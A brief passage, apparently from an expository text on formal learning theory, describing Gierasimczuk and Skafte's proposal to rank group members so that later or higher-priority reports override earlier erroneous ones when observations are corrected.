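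Gierasimczuk and Skafte try to fix this by ranking the members, so that the higher-ranked one prevails when two disagree. In the example, the group gets the right answer if the second member has priority and the wrong one if the first does. They describe one case where the ranking is obvious, in which a finite, fully corrected sequence of observations is cut into consecutive blocks and each member gets one. Every correction then comes in the same block as the error or in a later one, so members with later blocks should have priority. When the members gather evidence at the same time, the group needs another way to find out whose report corrects whose.
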